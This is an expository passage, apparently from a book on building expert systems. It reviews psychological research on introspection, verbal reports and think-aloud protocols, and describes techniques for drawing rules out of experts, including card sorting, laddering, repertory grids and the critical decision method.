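The same objection applies to the sugar factory, where a person can do well without knowing the equation by picking a number of workers (in hundreds) about halfway between the last output and the target (in thousands of tons). If the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just made 6,000, then 700 workers will produce 8,000 and 800 will produce 10,000, before any random change, and the experimenters counted both as on target. Somebody who used this trick could describe it in a sentence. But for a typical item in the questionnaire, people had to predict what 900 workers would produce when the current output was 6,000 tons. The answer is 12,000, which a good controller would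 have had little reason to learn.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), including one of the original experimenters, tested this idea in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. The factory has 144 possible combinations of previous output and workforce. Good controllers see few of them because they stay near the target, while bad controllers may see many more and so learn the answers to more of the questions. In the first experiment, 38 students had two blocks of 30 turns each and met, on average, only about 20 different combinations per block. As predicted, students who were on target more often had met fewer combinations, and those who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly. The two experiments also showed that this pattern holds only under certain conditions.

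The students got about 5 of the 12 questions right, and random guessing would have given them at most 3, so they had learned something they could report. Buchner and colleagues also expected the conflict between controlling the factory and answering the questions to disappear with enough experience. They cite Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989) for the point that someone who eventually works out a rule like the equation will do well on both. In *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997), Marescaux reviewed later work on the factory and found little support for a strong separation between being able to do the task and being able to explain it.

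The claim that some skill is completely unconscious is therefore weak. It may also be impossible to prove, because researchers have had to define this kind of learning by what it lacks, as a review by Paul Reber (2013; not the Reber of the grammars) points out. The more modest claim that matters to a knowledge engineer still holds: people can perform a task well without having any general rule for it, because what they know consists of remembered cases, fragments and tricks. Asking such people for the rule will not work, whether or not their knowledge is conscious.

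### Reasons that merely sound right

When an expert says nothing, the engineer at least knows that something is missing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, examined people who answer readily but wrongly. They argued that when people explain a judgment or a choice, they usually infer a plausible cause from general beliefs they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting any memory of the process.

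In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with smell.

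People also reported influences that had not affected them. In another experiment, students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, but 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Errors like these show that people can be wrong about their reasons. To explain where the wrong reasons come from, Nisbett and Wilson relied on an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, which compared participants with observers. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts in the file or the instructions, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how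 much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered the same questions from one-line descriptions. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
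| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers gave much the same reasons as observers who had only general beliefs to go on. The readers were right about intelligence, where the common beliefs happen to be right, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows that people are aware of their own thinking only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. I think this demanding standard is the most useful thing in the paper. Privileged access is an ability to report on one's own processing that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack.

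The experiments have several weaknesses. Each correlation in the table covers only five facts and uses group averages, so it can't show whether an individual reader knew how she had made up her mind. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They say their results don't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people told beforehand to pay attention to how they were thinking.

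Critics have also questioned whether the shoppers were wrong at all. A commentary published with *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) suggests that they may have compared the stockings from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it was at least as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead to the pair on the far right. Position would then predict the choice without being a reason for it, and the shoppers' denials would have been true. Nisbett and Wilson had made a similar guess, that people carried over a habit of shopping around before choosing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. A person could know how he compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison came out as it did.

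This is a good reply to the claim that the shoppers knew nothing about how they chose. But when the interviewer asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned the order in which they had looked. A knowledge engineer who wrote down their answers would have ended up with rules about stocking quality, which could not have distinguished between four identical pairs.

The strongest evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from applying their own standard with better methods. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights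 from the choices. Only 40 per cent of participants weighed up all the attributes and added them together, as earlier researchers had assumed everyone did. Morris and colleagues therefore also allowed for common short cuts, such as going by a single attribute.

For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Other people then saw all of a participant's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. These observers had much more information than Nisbett's observers, so this is fairly good evidence of privileged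 access.

I don't think the two sets of results conflict as much as they seem to. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and Nisbett and Wilson thought that kind of warning might help. The attributes were also listed openly and were respectable reasons for a choice, whereas hardly anyone thinks a stocking's position on a table is a reason to prefer it. If experts are similar, a physician may know fairly well how much trapped air matters to his diagnosis, but not know that the referral letter he read first influenced him. However, none of these studies tested experts, and their participants lacked the years of practice that could have made the choices automatic.

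### Can better questions reveal what happened?

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can lose track even of what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden asked 120 people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 26 per cent of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 other people, who noticed 27.5 per cent of the switches (*How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, 2006).

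Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the question was partly at fault. They repeated the experiment with 30 students. Each student went through three switches, and after two of them the experimenter just asked why they had chosen that face. After the other, an interviewer kept the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes taking the student back through the choice. She asked what the student had looked at first, what had happened next, and how they knew they had decided. She never asked why, because that question tends to produce justifications. Students detected the switch in 80 per cent of trials with a guided interview (20 of 25) and 33 per cent without one (16 of 48).

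The difference is large, but the experiment has two problems. First, the interviewer knew which photographs had been switched. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that they checked the recordings for hints about the faces, and that an interviewer who tries hard to help people remember is simply applying the method. But the interviewer could still have given an unintended signal, and using one who didn't know about the switch would have been a much better safeguard. Second, only 8 of the 20 detections came as soon as the student turned the photograph over. The rest came later, some of them after the experimenter had explained the trick.

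Noticing the switch also does not show that the students' accounts of how they decided were accurate. To notice it, they only had to remember which face they had picked, and half an hour spent recalling a face should help with that. The guided reports were richer, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208. One student described holding the first face in mind and laying it over the second like a tracing. That may be what happened, but nobody could check it. The safest conclusion is that people remember more about a recent choice than they say when quickly asked why they made it.

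### What should a questioner do?

If the steps have become automatic, the engineer should look for someone who still takes them one at a time, such as a trainee who is nearly qualified. With practice, the expert may have switched to a different method instead of just getting faster at the trainee's, so the engineer should check that the trainee's steps lead to the expert's answers. Alternatively, the engineer can give the expert a case strange enough that the usual routine doesn't work. Asking several experts also helps, since they are unlikely to all leave out the same things. A beginner can then look for gaps by following the resulting procedure to the letter, as the engineers did on Xerox's Pride project.

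If the skill never took the form of a rule, an expert pressed for one will probably invent it. It is better to ask small questions about particular situations, such as how many workers to hire when the factory has just made 6,000 tons, because the expert can answer those by using the skill. The engineer can then look for patterns across many answers. The expert may not recognise the rules the engineer infers this way.

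Plausible reasons are harder to deal with, because a fluent, sensible answer can be wrong without any sign of it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed after the event, and Ericsson and Simon's theory of think-aloud reports also depends on people reporting thoughts while still attending to them. So the engineer should ask about one case, straight after it happens, and ask what the expert looked at and did before asking why.

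Even then, it is better to test an expert's stated reason. If PUFF's physiologist had said that trapped air led him to diagnose emphysema, the engineers could have shown him the same case some weeks later with only the measurement of trapped air changed, to see whether his diagnosis changed too. They could also have asked another lung specialist to guess his reasons. If the guess predicted his diagnoses as well as his own account did, his account would not be evidence that he had special insight into his own reasoning.

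## How does protocol analysis work, and when can a think-aloud report be trusted?

In protocol analysis, a researcher records someone solving a problem, usually while thinking aloud, and codes the transcript to infer the steps they took. Speakers report their thoughts as they have them, so they have less to reconstruct than they would in an interview. But they may still leave out important steps, or work differently because they are talking. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, a psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, developed the standard theory of when such reports are reliable.

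Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that a psychologist needs a theory of how people produce verbal reports, just as a physicist weighing an object needs at least a rough theory of how the balance works. They treated a transcript as data, like eye movements or response times, that a good model of the person's thinking should be able to reproduce. They did not assume that speakers describe their own thinking correctly. They later expanded the theory into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993).

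### What can people report while they work?

The theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items. People can report these directly, but they have to retrieve anything else from long-term memory, or work it out, before they can talk about it.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might at different moments have in mind the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the answer 765, and could say each of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so there is no intermediate step to report. Long practice can compile a complicated task, leaving fewer intermediate steps to report.

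Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation, according to how much work a person has to do before speaking:

- **Level 1:** the person says something that is already in words, such as the digits in a mental multiplication.
- **Level 2:** the person puts into words something they were attending to in another form, such as the position of a tile in a sliding puzzle.
- **Level 3:** the person has to do extra thinking in order to report. A driver who must name every hazard has to keep checking whether each thing he notices counts as one. A puzzle solver who must justify every move has to come up with reasons.

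At Level 1, talking should neither change people's thinking nor slow it down. At Level 2, it may slow them down, but they should go through the same steps. At Level 3, it can change the steps, because people have to attend to information they would otherwise have ignored.

An experiment by Gagné and Smith in 1962 shows how large this change can be. Participants practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Those who had to give a reason for every move while practising with two to five disks found shorter solutions than the others, and afterwards solved a six-disk version in fewer moves and less time. In 1971, Wilder and Harvey found that people who gave their reasons silently saved as many moves as people who gave them aloud, so the improvement came from thinking of reasons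 rather than saying them.

This result is a problem for a knowledge engineer who asks "why?" after every step, because the expert may start to work more deliberately than usual, and the transcript will then describe a method he does not normally use. Ericsson and Simon gave a similar explanation for the false reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected. They argued that the interviewers had asked about things people never attended to, so people had to guess.

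### How does an engineer get from a recording to rules?

Each problem takes a long time to record and analyse, so the engineer first chooses a few that are typical of the expert's work. Shadbolt suggests having experts sort possible problems into types beforehand, to help the engineer pick a representative set. He also advises engineers to learn enough about the subject to follow what the expert is doing. Most people need some practice at thinking aloud, so he recommends one or two short training sessions with a simple task.

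The engineer should neutrally ask the expert to say whatever comes to mind while working, without explaining it. If the expert goes quiet, the engineer says no more than "keep talking". More specific questions produce weaker evidence, because an expert asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything about it. If the expert says without prompting that he is trying to get X first, and his next few actions fit that aim, the remark is much stronger evidence that he had it.

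An expert can report while doing the task (a concurrent protocol) or afterwards, often while watching a recording (a retrospective protocol). A retrospective protocol avoids interrupting the work and suits tasks that are too quick to talk through. Ericsson and Simon thought it worked best straight after a short task, while some of what the person had attended to was still in short-term memory. When asked a general question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", people may describe how they think the tasks should be done rather than how they did them.

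Shadowing uses a second expert, who comments while the first one works. This spares the first expert from talking while working, which Shadbolt says is more tiring than being interviewed. But the comments reflect the second expert's thinking, and he may be wrong about why his colleague did something. For example, a geologist can apply the same test to two rocks for different reasons.

The engineer should transcribe the recording soon, while people still remember what phrases like "this one here" referred to. The engineer then divides the transcript into segments, each short enough to contain one idea, and gives each segment a code from a list of categories. This list should be fixed beforehand, because an analyst who invents categories along the way can make almost any transcript fit a favourite theory.

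At least two people should code some of the segments independently, so that the engineer can check whether they agree. A simple percentage exaggerates their agreement, because two coders will sometimes choose the same code by chance. Suppose each of them labels 70 per cent of the segments as observations and 30 per cent as inferences. Even if they assigned the labels at random, they would agree on 58 per cent of segments (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 85 per cent, a common measure called Cohen's kappa gives

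(0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance.

Finally, the engineer works out which steps would produce the coded segments, writes them as rules, and tries the rules on new problems. The rules should predict the expert's answers and, as far as possible, the order in which he considers things. The test needs new problems because it is easy to write rules that reproduce the transcript they came from.

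### A worked example: DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Allen Newell, who worked with Simon for many years, analysed several people's attempts at this puzzle:

```
    D O N A L D
  + G E R A L D
  -------------
    R O B E R T
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told that D is 5. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) used a session with a participant known as S3 to explain how a computer might do part of the analysis. The table covers some of his first remarks, slightly shortened, and numbers the columns of the sum from the right.

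| What S3 said | Code | What the analyst has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Each D is 5 | Knows D = 5 | Nothing |
| Therefore T is zero | Knows T = 0 | He added column 1 and got 10, so he has 1 to carry |
| I have two A's, and two L's, and three R's | Looking for a letter to work on | Why he then goes to column 2 |
| Two L's equal an R | Working on column 2 | Nothing |
| Of course I'm carrying a 1 | Knows that 1 carries into column 2 | He remembered it from column 1 |
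| R has to be an odd number | Knows R is odd | Nothing, because he goes on to explain it |

At the second step, S3 doesn't say that he has added the two D's or that he has 1 to carry. The analyst can safely infer both, because the sum gives no other obvious way to get from D = 5 to T = 0, and S3 mentions the carry soon afterwards. His reason for choosing column 2 is much less clear. The new carry may have drawn his attention to it, or he may have been looking for R because it appears three times. He doesn't say, and the transcript fits both explanations.

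Waterman and Newell's program, PAS-I, fills such gaps by assuming that everything a person knows about the puzzle must have come from some earlier operation, and that once the person knows something, it stays available. Often more than one operation could have produced the same knowledge. In one of their examples, someone concludes that R = 7. He could have got this from the leftmost column, if G is 2 and nothing carries over (5 + 2 = 7), or from column 2, by trying 3 for L and adding the carried 1 (3 + 3 + 1 = 7). PAS-I chooses the explanation that best fits what the person already seems to know, here column 2. This is a sensible guess, but it deserves less trust than a step somebody said aloud, so a careful analyst marks the inferred steps.

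The analyst then looks for rules that would produce many of the steps. One that fits S3 is:

IF you have just found the value of a letter,
THEN find a column that contains the letter and work on that column.

According to Waterman and Newell, almost everyone who tried these puzzles had some version of this rule. Everyone also had a rule for going back and rejecting an earlier assumption if it led to an impossible conclusion.

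An analyst could reproduce the whole session by writing a separate rule for every step, but those rules would not help predict what S3 would do next time. A good analysis therefore explains a long transcript with few rules. This was difficult even for a puzzle that needs only simple arithmetic. Analysts wrote two different procedures to account for the session's 70 examples of S3 working on a column, but neither fitted all of them.

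The puzzle is also an easy case for the theory, since digits and letters are simple to say aloud. An expert looking at an X-ray or listening to an engine finds it harder to put thoughts into words.

### Does talking change how well people work?

By 1980, only a few experiments had compared thinking aloud and working silently under the same conditions. In one, Karpf asked 40 people to think aloud while they learned which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others to work silently. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the people thinking aloud took about 50 per cent longer. The features were visual, so this was the result the theory predicted for Level 2.

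Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked on the same problems silently. The two groups came from different laboratories, but they tried much the same approaches, including the unsuccessful ones, about equally often. Comparing approaches gives better evidence than comparing scores, since two people can reach the same answer by different methods.

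Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 paper *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while they worked with people who did the same task in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

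These results support the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining, and the finding for thinking aloud held whether or not the task was mainly visual. Although the average effect was near zero, talking could still help on some tasks and harm on others. Evidence about experts is also limited. In one study that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, clinical psychologists made two series of judgments, and some had to talk during the second. The talkers took two or three times as long, and a statistical model fitted to both series predicted their judgments less well than those of the silent group. Talking seems to have changed how they weighed the evidence. But the experimenter had also sometimes asked them to explain themselves more fully, so the study doesn't show that thinking aloud alone would have had the same effect.

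The best-known evidence that talking can do harm comes from a study of memory for faces. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing because the description seemed to interfere with the memory of the face.

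A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment and published the results in 2014. The difference was 4 percentage points when people described the robber straight after the video, and 16 when they waited 20 minutes before describing him. The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing and is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested.

Ericsson (2002) argued that verbal overshadowing is compatible with his and Simon's theory. People who think aloud are free to say whatever crosses their minds, whereas the witnesses had to produce a description, and few people normally remember a face as a list of features. This is a reasonable defence of thinking aloud, but knowledge engineers often want the kind of description the witnesses had to give. An engineer working with a radiologist could reduce the risk by letting her make each diagnosis before asking her to describe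 the image.

### What do people leave out?

Thinking aloud can leave a person's performance unchanged and still produce an incomplete report. Ericsson and Simon found that people tended to stop talking, or to say less, when they seemed to be under a heavy mental load. A silence in a transcript may therefore mean that something difficult was happening, and those are often the moments an engineer most wants to hear about. People also said little while handling objects. In one study, people solving puzzles by hand made plenty of remarks such as "Yep" and "Dammit", but not many about what they were trying to do.

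Researchers can get people to say more by making them tell somebody else which puzzle pieces to move, rather than letting them move the pieces themselves. But this changes the task, because people who can't try a move and see what happens have to plan it in their heads.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised similar doubts about process operators, who run industrial plant such as steelworks and chemical works. She had analysed operators' think-aloud protocols herself, and in a 1979 review she warned that what operators report may not match what goes on in their minds. Ericsson and Simon's theory gives reason to share her concern, because much of an operator's work is watching displays and adjusting controls, and a practised operator may do much of this without attending to the separate steps. An engineer who relies on the transcript alone could end up with a detailed account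 of unusual problems and almost nothing about routine control.

Some information also disappears before anyone can report it. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to turn one cord into a pendulum, and Maier hinted at this by brushing against a cord so that it swung. Nisbett and Wilson cited this as a case of people failing to notice what had influenced them. Ericsson and Simon pointed out, as others had not, that people who said the solution came to them in a single step didn't remember the hint, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. On their theory, the first group may have noticed the swinging cord only for an instant, then lost it from short-term memory as they acted on the idea.

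A written rule can be incomplete in the same way. In a 1970s experiment by Wilson, people learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rules they were using. A week later, they sorted the items again from their written rules, and strangers sorted the items from the same rules. All the results were fairly similar, but people's second attempts matched the strangers' more closely than their own first attempts. They had apparently known something the first time that they didn't write down. The engineers on Xerox's Pride project had used a similar method to look for gaps in their experts' rules.

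Recognition is the hardest thing for protocol analysis to capture. Shadbolt prints a transcript of a geologist thinking aloud as he examines a rock. The geologist says it is coarse-grained and has big crystals of orthoclase, a common mineral, and almost at once identifies it as Shap granite, a well-known English rock. He explains, "I know it just because everybody's seen SHAP GRANITE", and only then mentions the pink colour of the crystals, the clear quartz and the small black flakes of mica.

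The geologist named the rock before he mentioned most of these features, so they may have been checks on a decision he had already made. An engineer could still turn them all into a rule for identifying Shap granite, and the rule might work well. Even the coarse grain and large crystals may not be enough to explain how he recognised the rock, since other granites have them too. Ericsson and Simon thought that recognising something familiar could take as little as a twentieth of a second, and that only the result reached short-term memory. If so, the geologist could report that he was looking at the crystals and that he thought of Shap granite, but not how the sight of the rock brought the name to mind. More practice at thinking aloud would not help him report that step, because he never attended to it. To find out which features mattered, the engineer would have to test him on rocks with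 and without them.

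## Which techniques recover what interviews miss?

The geologist who recognised Shap granite at a glance could not say how he did it, but he could have told an engineer a lot about rocks if asked in the right way. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides elicitation techniques into three groups: studying the tasks experts usually perform, interviewing them, and setting contrived tasks. Protocol analysis belongs to the first group. Contrived tasks are unfamiliar exercises, such as sorting cards, that can reveal how experts reason without asking them about it. Shadbolt illustrates several techniques with the same subject, the classification of igneous rocks (rocks formed from molten material), so readers can compare what each technique produced.

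### Interviews with fixed questions

An unstructured interview helps the engineer get to know the expert and the subject, but the expert may dwell on whatever interests him and skip the rest. In a structured interview, the engineer plans the session. Shadbolt has the expert begin with a ten-minute outline of the task, covering the possible outcomes, what affects them, and the main rules connecting the two. The engineer then asks when each rule applies and when it doesn't, until the expert has nothing to add.

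The engineer tries to use only a short list of questions, or probes, each with its own purpose:

- "Why would you do that?" turns a statement into a rule.
- "How would you do that?" produces more detailed rules.
- "When would you do that?" shows how general a rule is.
- Asking about alternatives produces further rules.
- Asking "what if" a condition did not hold produces rules for the opposite case.
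- Asking about an unusual case brings out exceptions.

In one interview, a geologist said he would start with the size of the grains. The engineer asked why, and he explained that coarse crystals form when rock cools slowly deep underground, while fine ones form near the surface. When the engineer asked for alternatives to coarse and fine, he added glasses, which cool so fast that they have no visible structure. Next he would look at the colour, because light-coloured rocks contain a lot of quartz. The engineer could turn this into rules such as:

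IF the grain size is large,
THEN the rock is plutonic (it formed deep underground).

IF the rock is light-coloured,
THEN it has a high quartz content.

This is a lot to learn from five questions, and an engineer who knew little geology would probably not have thought to ask about glass. But two of the five were "why" questions, which tend to produce justifications, and the geologist answered them with textbook geology. His answers may be correct, but they don't show that he thinks about cooling when he identifies a rock. The interview also collects only what an expert can put into words, so it would have been no better than thinking aloud at explaining how he recognised Shap granite.

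In teachback, the engineer explains the subject to the expert, who corrects any mistakes. An engineer who took the first rule literally might say that any rock with large crystals formed deep underground. The geologist could then object that some volcanic rocks have large crystals scattered through a fine background. Teachback is good at catching the engineer's misunderstandings but less useful for finding things that never came up. An expert may also approve an explanation because it is sound geology, even if it isn't how he works.

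### Card sorting

For a card sort, the engineer writes the name of one concept on each card. The expert sorts the cards into piles and names the piles, then shuffles the cards and sorts them again on a different basis, until he can't think of another. Shadbolt's geologist sorted 18 rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine (a green mineral), quartz, silica and density.

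The engineer can read a rule for each rock from the results. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, one for each sort, and Shadbolt admits that such rules are long and cumbersome. Two conditions would have been enough for andesite, because it is the only one of the 18 rocks that the geologist put in both the fine-grained and medium-density piles.

The oddities in the results are more useful than the rules. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite went into the same pile in all seven sorts, so the sorts give the engineer no way to tell them apart. Geologists class dunite and lherzolite as varieties of peridotite, so the list had mixed a general type with two of its varieties. Rhyolite appears as a coarse-grained rock that formed at the surface, which contradicts the rule from the interview. Rhyolite is normally fine-grained, so this was probably a mistake by the expert or by whoever copied out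 the results. Shadbolt warns that experts may not apply their distinctions consistently, and an engineer can catch some of these errors by comparing the sorts with the interview.

Sorting is quick and works with pictures. A radiologist could group X-rays that look alike to her before trying to name what the X-rays in each group have in common. But each item has to go in one pile, so sorting loses the exceptions, and it doesn't show the order in which the expert checks things. Shadbolt recommends recording the session, because experts make useful asides and qualifications as they sort.

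### Laddering

In laddering, the expert and the engineer draw a diagram of the subject together. They start from one item, and the engineer uses fixed prompts to move around the diagram. Asking for examples leads down to more specific items, asking what several items have in common leads up, and asking for alternatives leads sideways. Asking for the key difference between two items shows how the expert distinguishes them.

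In one of Shadbolt's sessions, the engineer asked a geologist how to recognise dacite. The geologist started to describe how he would examine the rock, beginning with its fresh and weathered surfaces, but the engineer stopped him and asked for dacite's grain size. He said it was medium. The engineer asked for other medium-grained rocks, then for coarse and fine ones. When the engineer asked for the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite, the geologist said it was the amount of quartz. This gave the engineer a second way to divide the rocks, into acidic, intermediate and basic. One of the resulting rules was that a medium-grained, intermediate rock may be dacite.

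The engineer got a tidy classification by interrupting, but lost the beginning of a procedure. Laddering can also cover tasks and goals, so an engineer could return to the procedure later, but only if they noticed that the expert had been about to describe one.

The result also conflicts with the card sort, where dacite is in the fine-grained pile. Either one geologist did both exercises and contradicted himself, or two geologists disagreed or one of them made a slip. The card sort is probably right, since geologists usually class dacite as fine-grained. But an engineer who had used only laddering would have had no reason to question the rule.

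### The repertory grid

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in the 1950s to study personality through the distinctions people use when they think about others. The expert considers three items and says how two of them are alike and different from the third. His answer gives a construct, a scale with two opposite ends. He rates all the items on this scale, then repeats the exercise with another three.

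Suppose an engineer is interviewing a bank's loan officer about small businesses (the example and its numbers are invented). The engineer shows him three businesses at a time. For a bakery, a dental practice and a taxi firm, he says the first two have steady incomes, while the taxi firm's income goes up and down. For a bakery, a restaurant and a taxi firm, he says ovens and fitted kitchens are hard to resell, while cars are easy. For a restaurant, a taxi firm and a dental practice, he says the first two have many competitors. He then rates all four businesses from 1 to 5 on each of these three constructs.

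| Business | Income (1 = steady, 5 = unsteady) | Equipment (1 = easy to resell, 5 = hard) | Competitors (1 = few, 5 = many) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dental practice | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Taxi firm | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A simple way to compare two businesses is to add up the differences between their ratings. For the bakery and the restaurant, this gives

|2 − 3| + |4 − 4| + |4 − 5| = 2.

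The largest possible distance is 12, since there are three constructs and the ratings on each can differ by at most 4. The other distances are:

- restaurant and taxi firm: 4
- bakery and dental practice: 5
- bakery and taxi firm: 6
- restaurant and dental practice: 7
- dental practice and taxi firm: 9

The bakery and the restaurant are by far the closest pair, so the engineer asks, "You've rated these two nearly the same. Would you lend to them on the same terms?" Suppose the officer says he often lends to bakeries but hardly ever to restaurants. Either some of his ratings are wrong, or the grid is missing something that matters to his decision.

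When the engineer asks what it could be, the officer says that a restaurant often depends on one chef, who may leave. The engineer adds dependence on one person as a fourth construct, and the officer gives the bakery 2 and the restaurant 5, which raises the distance between them from 2 to 5, out of a new maximum of 16. But the officer also gives the dental practice a 5, and he is happy to lend to dentists. So dependence on one person can't be the whole explanation, and may not be the real one. The engineer could now describe a restaurant with two equally good chefs and ask whether the officer would lend to it.

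An ordinary interview could have reached the same point, but the engineer would have had to notice that bakeries and restaurants sounded alike. Anybody could notice this with four items, but a computer is much more reliable with 30 items and a dozen constructs. Shadbolt shows a grid of the planets in which the software paired Jupiter with Saturn and Neptune with Uranus, then joined the two pairs. An astronomer would recognise this group as the four giant planets, although nobody had entered that category.

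The software also looks for rules that connect the constructs. It found that big planets have rings, with one exception among the eight it checked, but with so few planets, a rule can fit well by chance. Like card sorts, grids show which things an expert considers similar but not what he does with them.

### Twenty questions and tough cases

In a limited-information task, also called twenty questions, the engineer has a case in mind and tells the expert almost nothing about it. The expert has to ask for the information he needs, and the engineer gives short answers. His questions and their order suggest how the expert approaches such a problem.

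Shadbolt prints part of a session with an expert in lighting for factory inspection. The expert established that the object was large and made of wood, asked for its dimensions and whether to inspect all its surfaces, and only then asked about the fault. It was pencil marks about half an inch long, on dark unfinished wood. The expert said this was a contrast problem, and that the next step would be to go and look, because graphite sometimes reflects light, depending on the wood. The session produced rules such as:

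IF the fault is black
AND the object is dark,
THEN contrast is a problem.

Anyone could have guessed this rule, but the order of the questions was more informative. Programs often collect the right data in an order that no expert would follow, a complaint physicians made about PUFF. The order partly reflects the game, though, because a real customer would probably mention the pencil marks in the first sentence, and the expert would not need to begin by ruling out fruit, vegetables and cows.

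Each session covers only one case, and the engineer has to know enough about the subject to answer the expert's questions. Shadbolt suggests having a second expert play a customer on the telephone, so the engineer doesn't need that knowledge. However, experts sometimes invent extremely difficult cases to test each other.

Engineers can constrain a task in other ways, such as limiting the time. An interpreter of aerial photographs might get two minutes with a picture he would normally study for hours, then have to say what he saw. This can show what he looks for first. It may also make him use a shortcut he would not normally rely on, so the engineer should check the result against the interpreter's ordinary work.

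Tough cases are rare or difficult ones that break the expert's usual routine, so they are a good way to uncover steps that have become automatic. They can't be scheduled, so the engineer may have to ask the expert to take notes when one occurs. They are also a poor guide to routine work, because the expert may switch to a method he uses only when his usual one fails.

### Going back over one incident

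Some of the most important decisions happen where nobody can stop to sort cards or think aloud. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method for people such as firefighters, who have to size up a situation quickly and act. Shadbolt describes it as a mixture of interviewing and protocol analysis, built around one incident from the expert's own experience. The expert first recounts the incident, and the interviewer then goes back through it three times:

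1. **Timeline.** They put the events in order and mark the points at which the expert made a decision.
2. **Deepening.** At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert could see, hear or smell, what he was trying to achieve, and whether he was reminded of an earlier incident.
3. **What if.** The interviewer asks what would have changed if some feature had been different, what mistakes were likely, and what a novice might have done.

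In Klein's best-known example, a fire lieutenant and his crew were fighting what seemed to be a kitchen fire at the back of a house. He suddenly ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. When he reviewed the incident with an interviewer, he recalled that the fire had not died down when they sprayed it, that the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and that the fire was strangely quiet, all of which a fire under the floor would explain.

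If an interviewer had asked the lieutenant for his rules about leaving a building, he probably wouldn't have mentioned the quiet. But he gave his account after learning about the basement, which could have influenced what he remembered and how important it seemed. His memory that the room was hot is more trustworthy than the conclusion that the heat made him leave.

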